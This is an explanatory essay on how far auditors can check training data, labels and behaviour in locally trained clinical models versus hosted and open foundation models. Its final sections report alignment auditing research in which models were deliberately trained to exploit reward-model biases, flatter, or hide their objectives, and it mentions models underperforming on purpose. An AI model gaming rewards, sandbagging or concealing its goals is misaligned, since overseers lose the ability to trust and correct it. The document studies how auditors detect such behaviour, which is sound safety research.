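# Auditability and data provenance in pretrained foundation models and locally trained systems

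## What each kind of system leaves for an auditor to examine

An audit systematically checks an AI system, or how it was developed, against stated criteria. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish auditors who work inside an organisation, outside auditors it hires, and third parties it does not hire, such as regulators and journalists. Auditability is the degree to which auditors can get enough evidence to confirm or refute a claim about the system. For a machine-learning model, much of that evidence is in the training data. Data provenance is the record of where that data came from, on what terms it was obtained, and how it was processed before training.

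How much of this evidence an organisation has depends largely on how it obtained its model. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. In *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions*, Ghosh, Khezrimotlagh and colleagues (2026) put the number of such readmissions in the United States at 3.8 million in 2018, at an average cost of $15,200 each. The hospital could train a small model on its 40,000 records of past discharges, or it could send each patient's notes to a large language model on another company's servers and ask for a probability.

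### From records to weights

If the hospital trains its own model, the 40,000 records become training examples. Each example has a row of facts available at discharge, such as age band, length of stay and diagnosis group, and a label of 1 if the patient was readmitted within 30 days or 0 if not. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a row and returns a probability *p* of readmission. Before training, the weights are arbitrary, so the probabilities are too.

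The loss measures how wrong a probability is. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual choice is

loss = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

where *y* is the label. If a patient did come back and the model had put the chance at 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. Had the model put it at 0.1, the loss would be about 2.30. Training works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, which is the gradient, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

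new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

It repeats this over the examples, usually many times. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop of forward pass, gradient calculation and weight update for a language model with 1.6 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Only the examples differ. A language model trains on stretches of text, and the label is the next token (a word or piece of a word), so nobody has to label anything by hand.

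Each weight in a finished model is its starting value plus the sum of many small updates. The individual updates cannot be recovered from the final weight alone, just as 12 could be 7 + 5 or 9 + 3. The updates also depend on one another, because each gradient is calculated using weights already changed by earlier examples. One patient's influence therefore cannot be removed simply by subtracting her contribution.

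A pretrained model also has too little capacity to store a full list of its training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a public Swiss language model, could store about 252 billion bits. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first generation of Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 17 bits per token, enough to identify one token in its text vocabulary of 131,072, the training text comes to about 255 trillion bits, a thousand times the model's capacity. The true ratio is smaller because text compresses well, and applying the 3.6 figure to Apertus is an extrapolation from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. But the gap is far too large for either correction to close.

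Some passages of training data survive whole in a model's weights. The US Copyright Office has concluded that weights can contain copies of works that a model has memorised, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*. However, the weights are not an index to the training data.

All of this also applies to the hospital's small model. A logistic regression, about the simplest model the hospital could train on these records, might have thirty weights, which is too few to list 40,000 patients. The hospital can tell which records shaped its model only if it kept those records.

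### Kinds of model and kinds of release

A locally trained system is a model used by an organisation that holds its training data, code and training run. A foundation model is a large model that its developer trains on broad data and that other people usually then adapt to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term, with BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP as early examples. Pretraining is the first, broad training of the model, and fine-tuning is the later, smaller training that adapts it to one task.

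NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, pretrained and fine-tuned its own family of language models, called Lang1. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining them on 80 billion tokens of the system's clinical notes and 627 billion tokens of internet text. During pretraining, the models got better at reading comprehension, but their predictions of readmission and other hospital outcomes stayed close to chance or below it. Their predictive skill came from fine-tuning on up to 362,259 discharge notes labeled for readmission. The one-billion-parameter version took about 30 days to train on 64 high-end chips and cost roughly $180,000. So a locally trained system need not be a small table-based model or contain only local data. NYU Langone can vouch for its own notes much better than for the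 internet text that made up most of Lang1's pretraining data.

Developers release foundation models in three main ways. Users can reach a hosted model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, only through the developer's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Qwen or DeepSeek. For a fully open model, such as OLMo or Apertus, the developer also publishes the data and the training code. A few releases go further. *SwaFlow* (2026), a suite of experimental language models, includes 386 saved training states and the order of the training data, so anyone can regenerate the text used at a given training step.

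Open-weight releases document much less about pretraining than open-source ones. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases against 24 items about pretraining. The 27 open-weight entries met 5.19 items on average, and the 14 open-source entries met 16.07. Part of that gap comes from the grouping itself, which was based partly on access to code and data. None of the open-weight entries gave access to training code or enough information to replicate the data, while all the open-source entries gave both. However, none of the open-source entries met the requirement for reporting the mix of languages in the corpus, although an auditor with access to the corpus can measure it directly.

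"Open source" is a less precise label than "fully open". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires an open-source AI system to come with its code, its parameters and "data information", a description of the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require all of the data. The security writer Bruce Schneier objects in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a definition that permits secret data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative answers in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that the law often forbids sharing data that it allows people to train on. Medical records are the main example, and a good description would let another hospital assemble a dataset with the same structure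 from its own patients.

A hospital may have a fair reason to withhold patient records, but a description of them does not help an auditor much. It can help someone build a similar system, but it cannot show whether a particular record was in the training set or was labeled correctly. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) makes the related point that studying a model involves understanding the data and procedures behind it. A hospital that published everything except its patients' records could meet the Open Source Initiative's definition without making its model fully open for auditing.

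### What the hospital holds in each case

Accuracy alone does not rule out the hosted model. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly picked patient who was readmitted higher than one who was not. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *MedJev* (2026), a language model with no training on the task and supervised models trained on labelled admissions all scored between 0.65 and 0.69 on 30-day readmission. The language-model system in *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026), which also used no training labels, scored 0.041 below the best supervised model.

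*A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared hosted and locally trained models at two medical centres on a related task, predicting which emergency patients would return and need admission. At Weill Cornell, the hosted model Gemini 2.5 Flash beat the best locally trained model, 0.746 to 0.723. At Vanderbilt, a plain logistic regression scored 0.799 and the hosted GPT-5 mini 0.789, a difference well within chance. Because the results were close and depended on the site, what each option leaves for an auditor to examine matters when choosing between them.

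The hospital could also combine the two options by downloading either an open-weight model or a fully open one and fine-tuning it on its own records.

| | Own model | Fully open model, fine-tuned | Open-weight model, fine-tuned | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | All 40,000 records | Own records, plus the published pretraining data | Own records only | Only the records it sends |
| Labels | All | Those used in fine-tuning, plus any the developer publishes | Those used in fine-tuning | Only those on its own test cases |
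| Code | Data extraction and training | Fine-tuning code, plus the developer's training code | Fine-tuning code | Code that calls the service |
| Logs | The whole run | Fine-tuning run, plus whatever the developer publishes | Fine-tuning run | Its own queries and the replies |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Version control | Hospital | Hospital, from the download onward | Hospital, from the download onward | Developer |
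| Power to retrain | Complete | Fine-tuning; pretraining in principle | Fine-tuning only | None, beyond any fine-tuning the service offers |

The column for the hospital's own model shows what a hospital could hold, but real hospitals hold less. In *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) built almost exactly the model in the example, using 41,935 discharges from a hospital in Taiwan. Their extract had no stable patient identifier, so they could not tell how many different people the discharges represented. A field that seemed to record earlier readmissions was blank in 99.9% of cases. The data also did not show returns to other hospitals.

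Hosted models also leave some documentation for an auditor to examine. In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model must give firms that build on the model documentation that includes the type and provenance of its training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers of free and open-source models can be exempt if the model does not pose what the law calls systemic risk. A hospital that downloads weights may therefore get less documentation than one that pays for a hosted service. Fine-tuning the model does not normally make the hospital responsible for documenting it as its provider, because the Commission's guidelines apply that duty only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

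### Four questions inside "can it be audited?"

People who ask whether a model can be audited may want to know what went into it, what it does, why it does it, or whether anyone can change it. A system can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. The Taiwanese model is a useful example because its makers had to face all four questions.

An earlier version of the work used an incomplete readmission label. The raw data recorded readmissions on days 1 to 14 and days 15 to 30 in separate fields, and that version used only the later window, which gave a readmission rate of 9.7%. While revising the study, Po and colleagues went back to the raw fields, found the mistake, rebuilt the label from both windows and reran everything. The corrected rate was 20.8%. Nobody could have found the error in the weights. Finding it required the original fields and someone deciding to check them,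 which evidently had not happened the first time. A hospital using a hosted model has only the developer's account of the training data, whereas with a fully open model it can inspect the published files. Confirming that those files produced the weights also requires training steps that an outsider can replay.

An auditor can test what a model does, and here a hosted model is at much less of a disadvantage. The test needs patients with known outcomes, which the hospital has whichever model it picks. Po and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.816 on the following year's discharges, but only 0.539 for patients discharged to another facility, which is little better than guessing. Liu and colleagues scored hosted models at two sites without seeing the models' weights or training data. Such a test covers only the version running that day. Cen and Alur also point out that queries alone cannot establish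 whether the developer followed good practice. How much other kinds of access would add depends on the claim being audited.

It is harder to establish why a model gives the answers it does. The Taiwanese model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its developers could calculate how much each input contributed. A single category, "planned admission or discharge", accounted for 62.5% of the total importance. In the validation year, 74% of the patients in that category had a recorded return. The data did not distinguish planned returns from unplanned ones, so the model may largely have been identifying patients who already had an appointment. For a language model with billions of weights, access to the weights does not give as clear an answer. A hosted model will readily give reasons in prose, but those also need checking. In Liu and colleagues' study, Gemini wrote patient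 summaries and then used them in its own predictions, and about 24% of the summaries contained at least one clinical fact that the record did not support. An auditor may also want to know which training examples caused the behaviour, which is a different question from which inputs mattered for one patient.

Whether anyone can change a model depends on access to its weights and the means to retrain it. Po and colleagues removed the planned cases and refitted their model, and the AUROC fell from 0.816 to 0.726, which is probably the more useful figure. Refitting models of this size takes little compute. Liu and colleagues trained and ran their conventional models in under three minutes per site on ordinary processors. A hospital with a hosted model can change the instructions and examples it sends, but not the weights. At Weill Cornell, three worked examples of each outcome raised Gemini's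 score from 0.703 to 0.746, though at Vanderbilt extra examples brought no consistent gain. A hospital can fine-tune an open-weight model, but it has never seen the data used to train the base model. A fully open model in principle allows any change, but Apertus was trained on a supercomputer with 15 trillion tokens, nearly 48 times what NYU Langone used for its one-billion-parameter model. A hospital that found a fault in that corpus would have the files it needed to retrain the model but very likely could not pay for the run.

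## The argument that in-house models can be inspected and corrected

The gap between what a hospital holds for its own model and for a hosted one supports an argument for training in-house, which has four premises:

1. Whoever trains a model holds its data and training records.
2. Whoever holds these can find the cause of an error.
3. Whoever finds the cause can fix it by changing the data and retraining.
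4. Users of a pretrained model can do none of this.

The conclusion is that an organisation that must answer for a model's mistakes should train the model itself.

The Taiwanese readmission model fits the argument well, since its developers could correct their incomplete label from the raw fields. If a vendor had made the same mistake with a hosted model, counting only readmissions from days 15 to 30, a customer could have noticed that the predicted probabilities were about half what they should be and scaled them up. But the model would still have been trained to rank patients by their chance of returning in days 15 to 30, and the customer would have had no training labels to check.

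In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with locally trained models but could not examine either GPT model's architecture or training data. They had to judge reliability from the outputs, for instance by checking whether events given a 30% probability happened about 30% of the time.

Many in-house teams keep poor records. This only partly weakens the argument, because a team can start keeping better records before its next training run, whereas a hosted model's customer cannot improve the developer's records. But even good records may not show what a model has learned. A project on pneumonia ran into this problem in the 1990s.

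### The model that treated asthma as protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable if-then rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

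The pattern was real because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit could have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

Testing the model on other patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault, because the asthmatics among them had also gone to intensive care and the model's low-risk rating was correct for them. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that learning such patterns gives a model high test accuracy. He considers the same model good for a health insurer but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer presumably wants to know what will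 happen to patients under the usual care, which the model predicts correctly.

The project's members rejected the neural networks and used logistic regression. They knew several ways to remove the asthma fault from a network, but they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, so a network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home.

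### How an additive model exposed the fault

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died, and recorded 46 facts about each. They trained a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which has the form

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. β₀ is a baseline. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that depends on one fact, such as age, and each *f*ᵢⱼ depends on a pair of facts, such as age and cancer. Logistic regression is the special case with only straight lines and no pairs. The model adds its terms together, so a clinician can draw each one as a graph and see how much it raises or lowers the risk. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, few enough for a clinician to look through all of them.

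The asthma term was negative, consistent with the old rule. Suppose the baseline is −2.2, a probability of about 10%, and the asthma term is −0.5. An otherwise average patient with asthma then scores −2.7, or about 6%. Without retraining the model, a clinician can set the term to zero, which brings the patient back to 10%, or redraw it as +0.5, which raises the probability to about 15%. Caruana and colleagues also centre each term so that it averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions as a whole.

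The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, which the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably learned such patterns about chest pain and heart disease, but nobody knew because the rule-based system had produced no rules about either. This inference comes from the data rather than from examining the network. If it is right, the project had good reason to worry about faults it could not see.

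A neural network trained on the same records has no asthma graph to inspect. It combines the inputs through layers of weights, so the effect of asthma is spread over many weights and can differ from patient to patient. A tester could still compare the network's predictions for the same patient with and without asthma. This test needs no training data and works on a hosted model too. But the tester has to think of checking asthma first, whereas a clinician who reads through the additive model will come across it.

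The project trained its models on the same hospital data, so it was the type of model that made the fault visible. Holding the data still helped in two ways. First, the project could train a readable model alongside the network and use it to guess what the network had learned. A hosted model's customer cannot do this with data it has never seen. The readable model gives only a clue, because one dataset can yield many different models. Second, people who knew how the hospitals treated asthmatics could explain the pattern, which they could not have done from the model alone.

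Using a readable model reduced accuracy very little here. The additive model scored 0.858 on the pneumonia data, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees (small decision trees that each correct the errors of those before them), 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The comparison did not include a new neural network, but the 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on this dataset.

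Larger models are harder to read, even when they are additive. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of 30-day readmission from the records of 195,901 patients. It matched boosted trees, with both scoring about 0.783, but had more than 4,000 terms. Instead of reviewing them all, the researchers looked at the six largest terms for each of three patients. One patient had a predicted readmission risk of 93%, largely because of a long history of hospital stays, including 19 in the previous 12 months. This explains one prediction well, but a reviewer working this way could easily miss a fault like the asthma one. Caruana and colleagues recommend sorting the terms of large models by overall importance, but that would help less with finding faults that involve a condition few patients have.

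### When correct data produce a harmful model

Finding the cause of the asthma fault did not provide the data to fix it. The Taiwanese developers could rebuild their label because their raw data fields contained the correct information. The hospitals in the pneumonia case needed to know how often asthmatics would die without intensive care, but their records contained little evidence of this because most asthmatics had received that care. Collecting the missing evidence would have meant withholding intensive care from people at high risk. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising patients' care to get cleaner data is usually unethical.

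The project could have changed the data and retrained the network in three ways, each with a drawback. It could have left out asthmatic patients, but then the network would have had no examples of them to learn from. It could have removed only the asthma column, but the network could then have learned part of the same pattern from related features such as wheezing or chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues warn that this can happen whenever correlated features are removed and a model is retrained. Finally, it could have relabeled every asthmatic patient as a death to reflect the intensive care they had needed, but the researchers thought this would have confused intensive care with death.

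Redrawing the asthma graph by hand avoids these problems, but the new value comes from a clinician's judgement, and the hospital cannot use its own test data to confirm that it is right. Asthmatics in those data died less often, so a model that correctly treats them as high-risk will probably score slightly worse than the faulty one.

The third premise therefore holds for mistakes in the data, such as a wrong label, if the correct value still exists somewhere. It does not hold when the data accurately describe how patients fared under one policy and the hospital wants to use the model to choose a different policy. The hospital then needs outside medical knowledge, even if its records are complete.

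### What in-house teams actually record

The pneumonia data also had gaps that retraining could not fill. The shape of the graph for heart rate seemed odd to Caruana and colleagues. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of the patients, and no patient had a rate between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently treated any rate in that range as normal and entered it as zero. Most patients also had a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, which could mean that it was never measured or that someone assumed it was normal.

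The researchers inferred the heart-rate rule from the gap in the data, so they evidently had no documentation of it. They had every row of the file, but the original measurements were gone. A model trained on this file cannot distinguish a patient with a heart rate of 60 from one with a heart rate of 115, and better record-keeping will not recover the old values.

The wrong label in the Taiwanese data had also survived one complete version of the study. In both cases the researchers looked closely enough to find the problem and then published what they found. A hospital's ordinary in-house model probably gets less scrutiny. These two cases show how such errors arise, but they are too few to show how common the errors are.

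Ireland's privacy regulator, the lead EU regulator for many large technology companies, has looked at a much larger group of systems. Between 2021 and 2025 it dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The companies included Google, Meta, TikTok and Airbnb, and the products ranged from language models to recommender systems and age checks. The first premise applies to companies that train such systems on their own users' data.

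The regulator recommended changes in most of these engagements. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that 72% of the supervision team's decisions involved transparency issues. The regulator told companies not to rely on privacy notices that were hard to find, did not address users, or covered features that people did not use. It also insisted that companies explain their use of personal data before that use begins, and that later explanations do not make up for a missing one. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate, such as keeping fraudsters from learning how a detection system works.

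These findings are weaker evidence about training records than the 72% figure might suggest, because transparency here mainly means what a company tells the people whose data it uses. A company could keep excellent training logs and still publish a poor privacy notice, or the reverse. The sample is also not random, since the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the supervision as voluntary and aimed at products that companies have not yet launched. The findings do show that companies with large legal departments and full access to their own systems often fail to explain properly what they do with personal data.

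### What local training costs or gains in accuracy

A hospital might accept imperfect records if its own model were much more accurate than a pretrained one, as was the case in Brown and colleagues' study. The models predicted which patients at Vanderbilt would go home within 24 hours, and which emergency patients in MIMIC-IV, a research dataset from a Boston hospital, would need intensive care within 24 hours. The researchers tested the GPT models on 1,500 randomly chosen records for each task. Locally trained boosted trees scored 0.847 and 0.894 on the two tasks, while GPT-4 scored 0.629 and 0.602. Showing GPT-4 five past cases, chosen where possible for their similarity to the patient, raised its scores only to 0.638 and 0.610.

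GPT-4's probabilities were also less reliable. On the Vanderbilt task, its Brier score was 0.251, compared with 0.134 for the boosted trees. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Brown and colleagues had used boosted trees to choose 15 of the Vanderbilt inputs from the record system's audit log, which somewhat favoured the local model, but this choice of inputs could not explain the gap on the Boston data. Both GPT models are now several generations old, which is a better reason for caution.

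Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicRealm*, tested newer models and found that which model did best depended on the kind of data. They compared 15 large language models with 11 conventional models and several smaller language models fine-tuned on the task. In predicting 30-day readmission from structured records such as test results, a locally trained neural network scored 0.825 and GPT-5, with no training on the task, scored 0.657. From discharge notes, GPT-5 scored 0.863 and another OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, scored 0.876. Both beat all the smaller fine-tuned models. Giving GPT-5 both the notes and the structured records lowered its score to 0.738.

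The amount of local data mattered too. The best conventional model for predicting deaths in hospital from structured records scored 0.943 when trained on the full dataset, but only 0.800 when limited to ten examples. GPT-4o scored 0.860 with a carefully written prompt that included examples. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, note that conventional training typically needs data from hundreds or thousands of patients. A small hospital, or one studying a rare disease, may not have enough data for an in-house model to be realistic.

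The strong results on discharge notes come with two problems. First, many researchers use MIMIC-IV, and outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's training data to rule out that it included some of these records. Second, the models' explanations for readmission were poor, even though the predictions were good. Five clinicians rated the written reasoning of the best model in each of four settings on a scale from 1 to 5. Their rating for clinical accuracy and safety was lowest for readmission predicted from notes, at 2.80, compared with 4.30 for deaths predicted from notes.

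Liu and colleagues used the two hospitals' recent records, which were much less likely to have been in a developer's training data. The near-tie at Vanderbilt is based on only 106 patients who returned and needed admission, so a sizeable difference could have gone undetected. At Weill Cornell, where the hosted model won narrowly, the two kinds of model made different mistakes. In a test group with 231 such patients, the hosted model caught 30 that the best local model missed, but missed 38 that the local model caught.

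Part of the hosted model's advantage at Weill Cornell may have come from its ability to read clinical notes. When Liu and colleagues converted the notes into numbers and added them to the best local model, its score fell from 0.723 to 0.666. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model they also tested, scored 0.713 at Weill Cornell and 0.730 at Vanderbilt, below the best locally trained model at each site.

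Choosing a readable model over the hosted one would have lowered performance at Weill Cornell but not at Vanderbilt. At Vanderbilt, the best local model was logistic regression, whose weights clinicians can inspect and edit, and the hosted model did no better. At Weill Cornell, the best local model was a set of boosted trees, which is much harder to read. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.691 there, 0.055 lower than the hosted model.

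## What an auditor can establish with each level of access

The comparisons at Weill Cornell and Vanderbilt used only the models' outputs, which are enough to compare accuracy. Outputs can refute a vendor's claim about accuracy, but they are much weaker evidence about training data, for example when a vendor claims that its model never trained on a certain set of patient records. Whether a system can be audited therefore depends on the claim being tested, so an auditor should choose the claim before asking for access.

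### Audits as hypothesis tests

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor presumes that a claim is true and rejects it only if the evidence would be too unlikely under that presumption. As in court, whoever disputes the presumption must provide the evidence. The auditor decides in advance how unlikely is too unlikely, and this cut-off determines how often auditors will reject true claims.

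Suppose a vendor claims that when its model gives a 30% chance of readmission, about 30% of those patients are readmitted. The hospital finds 200 past patients with that score. If the claim is true, about 60 of them should have been readmitted, and chance alone would usually keep the number between 47 and 73. If 80 were readmitted, the hospital can reject the claim. If 64 were, the result is consistent with the claim but also with a true rate of 35%, and the hospital would need a larger sample to tell the two rates apart.

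Claims that something never happens are harder to confirm because no number of good outputs can prove them, though one bad output is enough to refute them. If 3,000 randomly chosen notes produce no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate on notes like these is below about 0.1% (3 divided by the number of tests). The test gives no such assurance about unusual notes that the sample missed.

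Laws that require audits do not always define the test. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, normally using historical data. The city's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant", but Cen and Alur point out that key parts of that requirement are unclear. The rules also bar auditors from using inferred race or sex, so an employer that never recorded them may not have enough data.

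### What each kind of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines the main levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, often the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next token, which services usually report as logarithms (log-probabilities). White-box access covers the weights, gradients and activations (the numbers a network computes while processing an input), and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

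Cen and Alur use "white-box" differently, to include source code and the training procedure. A hospital that negotiates a "white-box audit" should therefore list what the auditor will receive.

| Claim about a readmission model | Access it calls for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It ranks this hospital's patients with an AUROC of at least 0.75 | Black-box | Past discharges with known outcomes |
| The service still runs the model that the hospital tested | Black-box or, more cheaply, log-probabilities | The same prompts, sent again |
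| No short addition to a note can move a high-risk patient below the alert threshold | White-box | A search guided by gradients |
| The training label counted returns on all 30 days | Outside-the-box | Raw data fields and the code that built the label |
| The training data did not include MIMIC-IV | Outside-the-box | The training data |

With black-box access, an auditor can measure average accuracy and run targeted tests, such as comparing predictions for the same patient with and without asthma. But Casper and colleagues stress that the number of possible inputs is vast, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Auditors also cannot test the parts of a system separately. If a hosted service returns no prediction for notes that mention self-harm, the hospital cannot tell whether the model or a separate filter is responsible. And a developer who knows the test cases can correct the outputs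 for those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

Log-probabilities make the outputs more precise. The hospital can ask whether a patient will return and read the probability that the model gives to "yes". Without them, it could ask the same question 100 times and count the answers, but 30 "yes" answers would only place the probability between about 21% and 39%. Both methods measure how likely the model is to write "yes", so the hospital still has to check that probability against what happened to real patients.

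With the weights, an auditor can search for failures much more efficiently, because the gradients show which changes to a note would lower the predicted risk most. Finding a failure refutes the third claim in the table. If the search finds none, that supports the claim more strongly than a few hand-written attempts would, but does not prove it.

With outside-the-box access, an auditor can establish how a model was developed. Cen and Alur give the example of a Facebook ranking algorithm that, around 2017, gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company detected the problem in 2019, and a whistleblower made it public in 2021. An auditor who had read the training objective could have questioned the weighting earlier.

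### The dispute over black-box access

Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. Their main reason is that one dataset can produce many models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on the architecture, the starting weights and other training choices. A single training procedure or architecture can also produce many different models. A hospital could therefore inspect a vendor's training files, find nothing wrong, and still not know how the finished model would perform on its patients. Querying the model provides evidence about the system the hospital will actually use.

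They add that the same test works on any model with the same kinds of input and output, that an auditor can repeat it cheaply, and that the developer does not have to reveal trade secrets.

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone miss rare failures and give unreliable explanations, and that auditors who want more scrutiny need more access. Cen and Alur agree that black-box access is sometimes too little, for instance when an auditor needs to know a developer's intentions. But they think that full access to the development process is often unnecessary, and that audits tailored to each system would be hard to do at scale.

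One dataset can produce many different models, which is a strong argument against auditing only the data. That argument doesn't justify limiting auditors to black-box access, because the weights are also specific to the model under audit. The case for withholding the weights therefore has to rest on cost and confidentiality. Casper and colleagues propose secure forms of access to address confidentiality, so much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the extra evidence justifies the cost.

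### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers have tested this by training a known fault into models and asking auditors to find it. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the fault was exploiting biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 of these biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never to admit why. The model also exploited biases outside those 47, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever reward models score highly.

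Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. They had to explain one of its odd behaviours and list others with the same cause. The three teams that could search a sample of the training data all found the documents and succeeded. The fourth had no access to the data and failed. The teams' access to the model also varied, so the missing data may not be the only reason the fourth team failed. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of four teams.

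The best-performing team needed only one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into components that are easier to interpret. An ordinary search of the training data for text about unwanted AI behaviour found the same documents. But when researchers started from an omelette recipe with unwanted chocolate, searching the data found only more recipes. The sparse autoencoder showed that components related to reward-model bias were active while the model wrote the recipe. White-box access let the researchers switch these components on and off, which established that they caused the chocolate to appear and connected the documents to the behaviour.

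Black-box tools did better in a larger experiment. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russian interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to disclose it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt.

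With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by dropping the chat format and having the model continue raw text from many varied openings written by a second model. When the agent wrote the openings itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. No white-box tool did as well as the best black-box ones. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the more effective training against disclosure. On the hardest group, no tool added more than 2.1 points.

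A hosted model's customer may still lack some of the access an auditor needs. Some of the black-box tools wrote the start of the model's reply or removed the chat format, which a hosted service may not allow. The agent also used some tools badly. In one case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, which related directly to the planted behaviour, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. None of the tools searched the training data, which had been so important in Anthropic's game. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

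### Reading a model's activations as text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to replace the missing training data with better white-box tools. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the audited model. One turns an activation *h* into a written description, and the other uses only that description to produce a reconstructed activation *ĥ*. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

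‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. If the reconstruction is close, the description must carry much of the information in the activation. The trained versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

The researchers gave this tool to an AI agent auditing a model that exploited reward models, the same kind as in the 2025 game. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent found the underlying cause in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to any training data. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder was trained only on generic text, but it started as a copy of the audited model and so required that model's weights. A hospital could therefore in principle use this method on an open-weight model, but not on a hosted one.

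Training data was still better evidence when the agent searched in the right place. When the agent had only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, it did well by searching, and the autoencoder added nothing. When it had all the training data, the agent did worse because it mostly searched data from the later stages of training.

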